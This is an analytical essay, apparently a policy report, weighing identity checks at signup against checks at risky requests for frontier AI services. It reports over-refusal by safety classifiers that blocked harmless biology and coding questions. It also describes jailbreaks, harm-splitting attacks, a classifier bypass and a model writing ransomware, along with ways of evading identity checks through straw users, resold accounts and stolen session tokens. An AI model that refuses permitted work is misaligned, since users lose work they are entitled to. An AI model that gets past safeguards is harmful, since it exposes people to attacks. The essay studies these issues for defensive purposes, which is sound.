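An AI service therefore cannot yet rely on the wallet, and Anthropic currently refuses digital IDs of any kind. Privacy advocates differ on whether better technology would change their minds. EFF says no form of age verification is safe. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst quoted in New America's *Tech Companies Want to Rein in Chatbots Before Congress Does* (2025), objects to mandating the technology "before it's privacy-protective", so she might accept a system that protects privacy.

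### The reply: capabilities too risky for unknown users

Anthropic's help page begins its explanation of ID checks with the claim that responsibility for powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it". This is a weak reason to check everyone who wants help with an essay, but a much more persuasive one for a model that can chain several exploits together and break into a company's network. If a service could only offer that model to anonymous users or refuse everyone, either choice would put companies at risk. The first would help attackers, and the second would keep penetration testers from using the model to find the same weaknesses before attackers do.

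A privacy advocate could answer that the tester should prove her qualification anonymously. This would be an improvement once suitable credentials exist, and it might be enough for moderately risky work. But a qualification doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and if she attacked a hospital, banning her pseudonym wouldn't be enough. For the few capabilities that could cause damage on that scale, being able to trace users seems worth the loss of privacy, as long as they know about it beforehand and can decline.

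A penetration tester could verify her work account and keep a separate, unverified account for questions about her health. An identity check at signup would prevent this, and a service that linked the two accounts by payment card or device would remove much of the privacy benefit.

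## Whether a service can recognise a risky request in time

If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the request-time check never happens and the user gets an answer. How often classifiers make mistakes partly determines whether this weakness justifies the much greater burden of checking everyone at signup.

The hit rate is the share of malicious users the classifier flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of honest users it flags. A service can usually catch more malicious users by making the classifier more sensitive, but it will also flag more honest users.

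### A worked comparison

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users. The other inputs are also assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- 100 of the users are malicious.
- The classifier flags 90% of the malicious users and 1% of the rest.
- The identity check wrongly fails 5% of honest people and stops half of the malicious ones.

The classifier flags 90 malicious users and 9,999 honest ones, so the service checks 10,089 people, of whom about 1 in 112 is malicious. Even with a classifier that seems accurate, almost everyone who has to show ID is honest, because honest users outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one.

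A signup check would lose 49,995 honest users and stop 50 malicious ones. The request-time check loses about 500 honest users and stops 45 malicious ones. In general, with H honest users, M malicious users, a hit rate h, a false-flag rate f, and an identity check that fails a share r of honest people and stops a share s of malicious ones:

- Signup check: honest users lost = r × H, and malicious users stopped = s × M
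- Request-time check: honest users lost = f × r × H, and malicious users stopped = h × s × M

Moving the check from signup to the risky request therefore multiplies the number of honest users lost by f and the number of malicious users stopped by h. In this example, the service loses 99% fewer honest users and stops 10% fewer malicious ones. If the hit rate is only 30%, it stops 70% fewer malicious users.

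| Check | People checked | Honest users lost | Malicious users stopped | Honest users lost per malicious user stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signup | 1,000,000 | 49,995 | 50 | About 1,000 |
| Request-time, 90% hit rate | 10,089 | About 500 | 45 | About 11 |
| Request-time, 30% hit rate | 10,029 | About 500 | 15 | About 33 |

Even with the poor classifier, the request-time check loses fewer honest users for each malicious user it stops. This holds whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-flag rate. But a service might still prefer the signup check if each malicious user could do enough damage. The signup check loses 49,495 more honest users than the request-time check, or about 9,900 for each additional malicious user stopped with the good classifier and about 1,400 with the poor one. Neither loss seems worthwhile to prevent spam. But if the model could help somebody kill thousands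 of people, losing 1,400 customers to stop that person would be easy to justify.

The false-flag rate affects the comparison less. If the classifier flagged 20% of honest users instead of 1%, the request-time check would lose about 10,000 of them, a fifth as many as the signup check. But it would also interrupt about 190,000 honest users who then passed.

### What the comparison leaves out

The model counts only the malicious users the identity check stops, so it leaves out deterrence, which may favour the signup check. It also leaves out honest users who give up when asked for ID. If 10% of honest people gave up, a signup check would lose almost 100,000 more of them and a request-time check about 1,000 more.

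The formula also assumes that the classifier and the identity check make mistakes independently. But an attacker skilled enough to get past one may well get past the other. Suppose that all ten of the malicious users whom the good classifier misses would also have passed the ID check. Checking at signup and checking at a risky request would then stop the same 50 people, so checking everyone at signup would add burden without stopping anyone else. If the ten got past the classifier by luck, the signup check would stop about half of them.

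Someone who fails a signup check may lose access to the whole service, while someone who fails a request-time check may lose only one answer. Malicious users also differ in how much harm they do, so stopping 45 impulsive teenagers could matter less than stopping one organised criminal.

The model also omits the option of refusing every flagged request. Doing so would block all 90 malicious users the good classifier flags, instead of 45, but would also turn away all 9,999 honest users it flags.

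### Published error rates

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on a deployed classifier, although they date from February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports recall, which is the hit rate for individual pieces of content, and precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. The fast classifier that looks for cybersecurity content had a recall of at least 90%. The reasoning model that then judges how dangerous the content is did less well:

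| What the reasoning model judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the monitor's flags on responses were therefore wrong. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard, filling it with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary requests. But dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use, which lowers precision. In the worked example, precision is 0.9% despite a hit rate of 90%.

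The reasoning model receives only the content that the fast classifier passes to it, so the system misses anything that either one misses. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the combined hit rate for prompts could be as low as 70% (0.90 × 0.778). The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI measured the two on different examples and the most dangerous content may be the easiest to recognise as cybersecurity.

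OpenAI also paid testers to look for weaknesses. In 2,151 hours, they found 132 confirmed cases in which the reasoning model failed to block something it should have. In another 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks, methods that each worked on all six test prompts. More skilled teams found them faster, which supports the worry that classifiers mostly miss the most capable attackers. OpenAI concluded that bypassing this one component took a lot of effort, and that its other safeguards would help catch people who managed it.

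OpenAI acknowledges that false flags also add to reviewers' workload and can delay the discovery of someone truly malicious. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,089 flagged users in the worked example would take one full-time reviewer about 1,680 hours, or most of a year.

### Fable 5's broad safeguards

Anthropic chose to accept more false flags when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about certain subjects, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes the requests Anthropic meant to catch, so it is not the false-flag rate, though some people, including a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief, have treated it that way. The share of users affected would be higher than the share of sessions, since most people have many sessions.

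The same practitioner said that in their team's tests, legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more than 5% of the time. Common terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly listed software flaw, often triggered them. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because a rate that is low across all users can be high for people who work in security.

The effect was more obvious in biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The model's safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

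The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, since half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine. The number of questions per subject was also small. Even if the classifier blocked 18% of all computer security questions, a sample of 15 would have about a one in 20 chance of containing no blocked questions. Those questions also tested knowledge, and the classifier might have responded differently to a request to write code.

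A larger benchmark also suggests that an average can hide serious problems in one field. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its score on a broad set of tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Whether the flag on the giraffe question was a false positive depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic initially made that scope very broad so that it could release the model sooner, and it intended Fable 5 to hand over most biology and chemistry requests. The flag may have been correct by that definition, but it was a mistake by the one used in the worked example, because the question was harmless. A company can therefore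 report a low error rate while interrupting many users who ask harmless questions.

Fable 5's safeguards also seem to have caught most dangerous requests. Anthropic said the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner sent it, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

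Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5, then restored it with a new classifier aimed at a bypass described in an Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to gmagazine. That figure covers only one known technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic admitted the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

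A classifier with a narrower target can affect far fewer people. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's restrictions on developing frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. Anthropic's more recent guidance, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, states that as of September the company's false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) and frontier model development. That leaves cybersecurity with a higher rate, but the guidance gives no numbers.

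### Wrongly flagged users

In February 2026, OpenAI mistakenly moved some Codex users from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2, apparently at least partly because of a bug that flagged people for cyber abuse. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that OpenAI was taking the model away from people through "false triggers about cybersecurity". OpenAI's remedy was identity verification, so honest users had to show documents because of the company's error. Verification did not always work, as the customer in *Ask HN* found.

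Users' posts cannot show how many people this affected, but the episode does show that the false-flag rate isn't fixed. A software fault can raise it suddenly for many people at once. If the rate rose from 1% to 10% in the worked example, the service would flag almost 100,000 honest users and wrongly fail about 5,000 of them.

Complaints continued after February. Vaughan describes an April report from a developer whom Codex flagged for reorganising an app's interface, which involved no security work. Another developer was flagged while optimising a machine-learning model for a competition. In a July post, Vaughan (2026) lists further cases and finds that they disproportionately involve security professionals, infrastructure engineers and others whose work uses similar vocabulary.

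This pattern strengthens the case for a verified tier, since vetting people in a few professions could prevent many of the false flags. The tier would not help the developer who was only changing an app's interface.

In October and November, hobbyists who used Codex to study the software inside their own devices reported warnings and account bans, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). One had been examining Samsung televisions. Claude users reported refusals but not bans. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI was fixing them. Matt Brown, a security researcher, was buying hardware to run models himself. If a classifier drives someone like Brown to an open-weight model, the service can't notice if that user later does something dangerous.

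Helton encountered both kinds of error. Claude Code blocked a harmless question about configuration options for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes. After Anthropic approved Helton for security work, Claude Code wrote ransomware, which Anthropic had said would remain off limits. One person's experience cannot show how often either error happens, but it shows that a system strict enough to block harmless work can still miss something it is supposed to block.

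Users can sometimes tell that something has gone wrong without knowing what caused it. Claude's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger a flag with text that somebody else wrote. A service that verifies identity at a risky request might then ask the user for a passport because of text on a web page.

### Harm split into harmless parts

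A burglar could ask one question about a brand of lock, another about which day residents of a street put out their bins, and a third about the price of ladders. Each has an obvious innocent purpose, so a good classifier should allow all three. Splitting a harmful task this way works even if the classifier judges every request correctly, because the harm lies in the combination, whereas a jailbreak exploits a mistake by the classifier. Wybitul makes the same point about dual-use questions and argues that better resistance to jailbreaks does not solve this problem.

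A service could ask for ID at each of the innocent-looking questions, but it would then check many locksmiths, homeowners and people who need a ladder. In the formula, this would raise the hit rate but also make the false-flag rate much higher. OpenAI lists the risk from splitting as "under-studied", so nobody can say with much confidence how much it weakens protection.

A service could instead look at an account's requests together. Someone who asks all three questions in a week is more suspicious than someone who asks one. This would help separate a burglar from most homeowners, but perhaps not from a locksmith who also fits burglar alarms, and it may not separate an attacker from a penetration tester.

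How much this helps depends on how many flags the service waits for. Suppose an honest user makes 100 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. A malicious user makes 20 risky requests, of which it flags 30%. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent and that the service withholds each flagged answer. The service could ask for ID after one flag or wait for three:

| When the service checks ID | Honest users checked | Malicious users checked | Risky requests answered first, on average |
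|---|---|---|---|
| After one flag | 63% | 99.9% | About 2 |
| After three flags | 8% | 96% | 6 or 7 |

Waiting for three flags before verifying identity spares most honest users the check and still catches nearly all of the malicious ones. However, the service answers more risky requests before the check, which may be acceptable if an attack takes hundreds of steps but not if one answer could be catastrophic.

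In practice, a service's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, and a developer whose project resembles hacking may be flagged repeatedly. Still, repeated attempts leave a pattern. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in about ten hours. The jailbreak succeeded at least once in 200 tries on 77.8% of the test requests. A service that judged each try separately might eventually let one through, but counting the failures would give it many chances to stop the account first.

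A service can link requests only if it keeps them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models, including traffic from businesses. It says the data will help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false flags. Anthropic logs any staff access to the data and says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. An attacker could wait more than 30 days between steps or use several accounts. A signup check would make it easier to connect those accounts, but it could not reveal what the same person had asked a competitor's service.

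### Data that would settle the question

The most useful false-flag figure would be the share of honest users a service flags in a month, broken down by field of work. Outside experts could review a random sample of flags and decide which requests were harmless, without relying on the company's definition of what its classifier should catch. Anthropic and OpenAI already have most of the records needed, and Anthropic's 30-day retention should give reviewers enough time.

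Hit rates are much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the malicious users whom the classifier missed. In the worked example, a 90% hit rate leaves only ten of them among 989,911 unflagged users. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of those accounts at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one. A company could instead start from confirmed attacks and report how many of the accounts involved it had flagged and how many useful answers it had already given them. That would still miss attacks nobody traced to the service, so the company should also hire testers to carry out long tasks, split into parts, from ordinary accounts without telling the people who run the classifier.

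A service could test what the identity check adds by randomly dividing users it flags for moderately risky requests into two groups, asking one for ID and sending the other to a weaker model. It could then compare how many honest people gave up, how many finished their work and how many accounts later turned out to be malicious. Malicious users are so rare that only a very large trial could measure that last outcome, but even a small one could provide a measured figure to replace the assumption that 5% of honest people fail the check.

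## How often people get around identity checks, and whether timing matters

The worked example is based on the assumption that an identity check stops half of the malicious users who face it. Nobody has published a measured figure to replace that assumption, or data comparing how often people evade checks at signup, before advanced access and at a risky request.

An evasion rate is the share of dishonest attempts that succeed, so calculating one requires knowing how many people tried. Companies mostly publish how many they caught. A service that catches 1,000 false identities might have missed ten or 100,000. The evidence is better on the methods people use and what they pay, and it gives some idea of when a check causes them the most trouble.

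### Forged and synthetic documents

Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) covers more than 27 million selfies, from many industries, that its software rejected for signs of fraud. Most of these attempts were crude, and in 86.2% of them the attacker showed the camera something like a mask, a printed photo or another screen. Only about a quarter involved AI-generated content. People who fed false video into the data stream were about three times as likely to use footage of a real person as an AI-generated face. Persona says that many of the people in these videos were tricked into recording them, or took money without fully understanding why. In 2025 it reported that criminal marketplaces were selling a person's details, documents and video selfie together for $12.

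*Deepfakes, social engineering and injection attacks on the rise* (2025), from Entrust, another verification company, similarly found that one in five biometric fraud attempts involved deepfakes. Both figures may understate the use of AI because they exclude fakes that passed, which probably include the best deepfakes.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that users of Chinese-language forums discuss services that make false documents with AI, but criticise the quality and warn that the operators may be collecting customers' photos.

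Identity checks use much the same camera and software at every stage, but the service has different evidence to compare with a forgery. Biometric Update's *87% of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa due to AI spoofing* describes more than 160,000 fraudulent attempts in one month that the verification company Smile ID traced to 100 faces. A service that verifies everyone at signup has the most faces to compare, so it has the best chance of noticing such reuse. A service that waits for a risky request has fewer faces to compare but knows more about the account. Checking before advanced access probably resists forgery best, because a reviewer can ask for evidence from someone else, such as an employer who will confirm the applicant's job.

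### Straw users

A straw user, who passes the identity check on someone else's behalf, doesn't need to forge anything because the document and the face are both real. Banks have a similar problem with money mules, as do gun shops with straw purchasers.

The best-known claim about straw users of AI accounts comes from Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated the Chinese resale market. She writes that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. In a footnote, she says this is based on "informal conversations and desk research". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* repeated the claim without that qualification. Qian also cites a documented precedent involving Worldcoin, a project that uses iris scans to prove that someone is a unique person. Dealers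 obtained scans for it in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

In November 2026, the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described a post on the Chinese social network RedNote whose author claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, paying villagers to pass Claude's checks. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed any completed deals, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians. Prices ranged from 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350) depending on the subscription, and the sellers gave no guarantee against a later ban.

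A similar business may exist in Russia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported in October that users were complaining of bans after verifying with Russian documents. A month later, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), citing the Telegram channel Baza, described a trade in verifying accounts with documents from citizens of other former Soviet countries.

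The most direct evidence comes from a related market for accounts on platforms that pay people to train AI models. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident and joined a group of account dealers. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an account in the reporter's false name, and the reporter stopped when the platform asked for a photo of an ID. The man said he obtained ten accounts a day. Another dealer complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his.

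If the service checks identity only at signup, a dealer needs the straw user for a few minutes and may never need to see them again. A later check that requires the same face is harder to pass because the dealer has to find the straw user again. The later check works less well when the straw user rents out the account instead of selling it, because a share of the earnings gives them a reason to stay available. Workers told AlgorithmWatch about arrangements in which the account's owner kept half of the earnings.

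A request-time check loses this advantage if the account has never been verified, because the service has no earlier face to compare and any willing person can pass. A verified tier also requires a professional record, such as past penetration testing, which most villagers don't have. However, a real security professional could still sell access.

### Accounts bought ready-made

Many sellers start by opening accounts in bulk. *Free tokens for sale*, a post by the login software company Okta, describes an AI video service with a free trial. Its logs recorded more than 105,000 automated signup attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. The post dates these attempts to between June 2023 and July 2026, but Okta's summary, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), puts them all in a single month. The rate is more than 30 times higher if the summary is right.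 Neither version gives the number of attempts that succeeded.

A signup check should work well against this kind of fraud, because email addresses cost almost nothing but a document and a live face are hard to produce 105,000 times. Okta proposes requiring a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, as a less intrusive barrier. It has not yet seen passkeys in any signup fraud it tracks, though that may partly be because few services require them and attackers have had little reason to adapt.

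Someone who passes the signup check can sell the verified account. The buyer never faces that check, so only a later one can stop them. Advertisements for these accounts are poor evidence of how often this works, because sellers also cheat their customers. AlgorithmWatch paid a dealer $100 for an account and received only a demand for another $50. A seller in Okta's research charged $40 for an account on the video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial.

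Business accounts are also vulnerable. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), citing a South Korean newspaper, says resellers have registered shell companies outside China, some in the United States, to obtain business contracts from Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service.

Special programmes attract fraud because they offer more than an ordinary account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes people most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for all three. A verified tier is therefore safer than a signup check only if the extra evidence it requires is hard enough to fake that it offsets the extra reward for fraud.

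### Stolen sessions

When somebody logs in to a website, the service usually gives their browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps them logged in. Malicious software can copy the token from the victim's computer. A thief who uses the token appears to have logged in already, so the service may not ask for a password or a hardware key.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers and released for free to advertise their paid collections. About 7% of the computers held Anthropic session tokens. Okta found 561 of these tokens, 164 of which had not expired when the criminals released the data on 2 August 2026. It also found 24 working API keys for other AI services. An unexpired token may still fail, for example because the provider has cancelled it, so the 164 tokens may not all have given thieves access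 to an account. Because the data came only from infected computers, it cannot show what share of all users are at risk.

Thieves can run up large bills. Okta cites a software architect who received a $25,000 bill and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million.

A signup check does not stop someone who steals a logged-in session, because the victim has already passed it. A request-time check also fails if the service only looks up whether the account is verified, since the thief has the victim's status. This is most serious for a verified tier, where accounts have relaxed safeguards. Kirk warns that stolen access also makes it much harder to trace other attacks to their source; in this case, the victim's name would be in the records instead of the thief's.

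A fresh selfie at the risky request would stop most thieves, provided the service compares it with the face from the original check. If the victim never verified, the thief could have a straw user pass the check. Tying each session to one device would interrupt people less, and it stops a copied token from working elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website also has to adopt it.

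### Resellers with many customers

Some resellers run a server that forwards customers' requests to the AI company through the resellers' own accounts and returns the answers, so the customer never gets an account. Chinese developers call such a service a "transfer station". Qian found these services selling access to Claude at 70–90% below the official price. The operators lower their costs by collecting free credits, exploiting discounts and dividing a $200 monthly subscription among several people. Some accounts were bought with stolen cards.

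The reseller can read all of its customers' requests. Some Chinese developers told Qian that selling records of these requests is the real source of profit, though she could not verify how often it happens. The reseller can also substitute a cheaper model. Researchers who audited 17 such services found that one version of "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. An attacker who pays a reseller for a model's dangerous capabilities may therefore not get them.

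The size of this market is hard to estimate. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported one occupant's claim that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sold access to AI models. IANS repeated the claim without attributing it to the occupant. It also mentions tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide but gives no source.

Counts from inside the systems are more reliable. Okta found 872 active users in customer numbers that one reseller had accidentally exposed. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and train their own models on the answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced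 it.

The three companies averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might well reach. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding signs such as repeated prompts and shared payment methods. It also used technical data attached to requests to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, one of the three companies. So a service can sometimes identify people without asking for their documents, at least when they are careless.

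To see how timing might affect a reseller, suppose it has 1,000 customers spread evenly across 20 accounts, and each account lasts a month. Each customer has a 1% chance of making a request that the classifier flags that month. An account with 50 users then has a 39% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), compared with 1% for an account with one user, so the classifier would flag about eight of the 20. Suppose also that the reseller can hire a straw user for $30 per check, about the price of the iris scans.

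| When the service checks identity | Checks per month | Cost to the reseller | Who must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signup | 20 | $600 | Any willing person |
| At a risky request | About 8 | About $240 | Any willing person |
| At both, with the same face | About 28 | About $840 | The original person again, for each flagged account |

Even checking identity at both signup and the risky request costs only 84 cents per customer. A check only at the request costs the reseller less than a check only at signup, because 12 of the accounts never need a verified identity. The later check hurts the reseller most when the person who first verified the account cannot return. The reseller then loses eight accounts and interrupts service for 400 customers, which might persuade it to turn away people who make risky requests. Using both checks therefore seems much stronger against resellers than using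 either alone.

No reseller appears to have said publicly how Anthropic's April 2026 checks affected its costs. The available prices give little sign that cheap access ended. Qian reported the discounts of 70–90% in May, and in July Okta described a reseller that still charged 5–15% of the official price. But Anthropic was checking only some users. That reseller also said it used accounts with free credit from Amazon's cloud service, and Anthropic's checks on Claude accounts presumably did not apply there.

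The most expensive account in the Indonesian advertisements was listed at about $350. If that included one month of the $200 subscription, roughly $150 would be left for the straw user, other expenses and the seller's profit. HK01's prices don't show how the seller divided that money or what a similar account cost before April.

### What the published counts leave out

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026). The increase could mean that more people broke the rules, that Anthropic got better at catching them, or that it changed what it looked for. The total includes bans for all kinds of violations, and Anthropic does not say how many involved false identities. It reversed 42,000 of the bans on appeal.

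Counting attempts instead of people can also hide how many attackers get in. If 100 attackers each fail nine times and pass on the tenth, the software rejects 90% of attempts, but every attacker gets in. Persona counts each retry separately and treats every rejected selfie in its data as fraudulent, although its customers set different thresholds for rejection.

A fall in detected fraud is also ambiguous, because forgers may have become less common or harder to catch. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reports that document fraud fell to 2.5%, a 44% decline over two years, but Entrust also warns that fraud is becoming more sophisticated.

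Fraud figures for each stage are not enough to tell whether the timing of a check matters. Smile ID's *Digital Identity Fraud in Africa* (2026) found five times as many fraud attempts in 2025 when existing customers authenticated as when new customers joined. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) called account creation the riskiest stage, with suspected fraud in 8.3% of attempts. Both can be true, because people log in far more often than they open accounts. If a service had 1,000 signups and 100,000 logins, fraud in 8.3% of signups would be 83 cases. Five times as many at login would be 415 cases, or about 0.4% of logins. Neither report's figure shows how many attackers succeeded.

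Laboratory tests can measure an error rate because the testers know how many false documents they submitted. NIST's limit of accepting one fraudulent document in ten applies to these tests. But a scanner's error rate doesn't count straw users with genuine passports, who may be the more common problem.

### A trial that would compare the moments

A service could measure how often people get around identity checks by hiring teams of testers to pose as dishonest users, since it would then know how many attempts were made. It would randomly assign each team to face a check at signup, before using an advanced capability, or when making a risky request. Every team would get the same budget, perhaps $500, and 30 days to complete a harmless task that the service's classifier treats as dangerous. The staff who run the checks would not know which accounts belonged to testers.

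Each team would use one method to get around the identity check. Some would submit forged documents made for the test, and others would hire people who agree to pass the check for them or share an account among several people. To imitate a stolen session, one tester could let another use their logged-in account. The testers would need legal permission to use false documents, so a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute might be the best organiser.

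The main result would be the share of teams that completed the task, counting each team once, however many times it tried. The organisers should also report how much the successful teams spent and how many accounts they lost. With about 93 teams per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, say, 50% of teams succeeded when checked at signup and 30% when checked at a risky request. Comparing checks at all three points would take about 280 teams for each method of evasion. The trial would not measure deterrence, because paid testers have no reason to fear punishment.

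A fourth group could verify their identity at signup and then have to submit a new selfie of the same person if the classifier flagged them. If teams with straw users failed much more often in this group, the second check would be worth the interruption. If they succeeded just as often, dealers could probably keep their straw users available for the second check, and asking honest users to verify twice would be hard to justify.

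## Who is shut out, and when exclusion costs most

Some honest people cannot verify their identity at all. They may lack a document that the service accepts, or the software may fail to match their face to their ID photo. The service may exclude their country or require a professional record they haven't built yet. Others could pass but give up. How much they lose depends on when the service asks for verification and what it withholds from people who fail.

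### No accepted document

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The figure was just over a billion in 2017. The World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* combines survey answers with official sources such as UNICEF, because no single accepted measure covers both adults and children.

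More than half of these people are children whose births nobody registered, so the number of adults without an ID is probably below 400 million. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, but in nine countries there fewer than 70% do. In some places men are much more likely than women to have one, and the gap reaches 20 percentage points in Niger.

An AI service that stopped asking for ID would still not reach all adults without one. About 41% of them say they cannot buy a SIM card, so many may struggle to get online at all. Many people who count as having an ID could also fail an AI service's check. Anthropic, for example, refuses mobile licences and temporary paper IDs, so a driver who has just renewed a licence may have to wait for the new card.

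In the United States, 2.6 million adult citizens, about 1%, have no government photo ID, according to the Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity*. The University of Maryland's *New Voter ID Laws May Stop Millions From Participating in 2024 Election* puts the number without a current driving licence at 20.76 million. Many of them could use a passport or a state ID card instead, so the number an AI service would turn away lies between the two figures.

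Both figures come from surveys about voting. The Center also estimates that 34.5 million people either have no licence or state ID card, or have one without their current name and address. That larger number matters less here because an old address could keep somebody from voting, but Anthropic's published rules don't require a current one. An old name could cause more trouble if the service compares the document with an employer's records.

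The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *New CDCE Survey Shows Millions Lack ID* reports that Black people (18%) and Hispanic people (15%) are more likely than others to lack a licence. Among Black people aged 18 to 29, the share is 30%.

### Failing the automated match

The best evidence on false rejections comes from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration. The researchers tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people from across the country. Between August 2023 and April 2024, each participant used their own phone to photograph an ID and take a selfie, once for each system, in random order. The researchers counted a false rejection whenever a system failed to verify a genuine person, whether the cause was a blurry photo, the document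 or the face.

The vendors appear under code names:

| Vendor | False rejections | Range allowed for chance | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
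| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Dingo therefore rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, compared with 15.8% of everyone. A system with "none" in the last column may still treat groups unequally. Only 576 participants were in the darkest skin-tone group, and the range of rejection rates that counts as equitable is wider for small groups. Badger could have rejected 22% of this group and stayed within its range. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to their upper limits for the group.

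The study may understate the problem, because it leaves out people who quit partway through, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. It may also overstate how many people an AI service would turn away, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again. Anthropic offers several attempts and says that better lighting or a different ID resolves most failures. If each attempt had an independent 10.5% chance of failing, only about one person in 860 would fail three in a row. But a worn card or an old camera will spoil every attempt, so the true rate must be higher.

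Tests by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2025 suggest that checking the ID document often causes more trouble than matching the face. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that seven document checkers wrongly rejected between 0.6% and more than 97% of genuine IDs, and that four of them missed the department's minimum standard. The IDs came from only two states, Maryland and California. Face matching went better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met every minimum standard, although three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users. Some systems had trouble extracting the portrait from the ID before they could compare it with anything.

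In an earlier round of these tests, document errors varied by issuing state and phone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. An honest person may therefore fail because of where they got their licence.

These results don't include a rate for Persona, which both AI companies use. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists the six companies that a 2023 GSA privacy document names as involved in the study, and Persona is not among them. Still, given these results, the 5% false-rejection rate in the earlier worked example looks optimistic for a first attempt. At Marmot's 10.5%, a signup check on a million users would reject about 105,000 honest people, and a request-time check would reject about 1,050.

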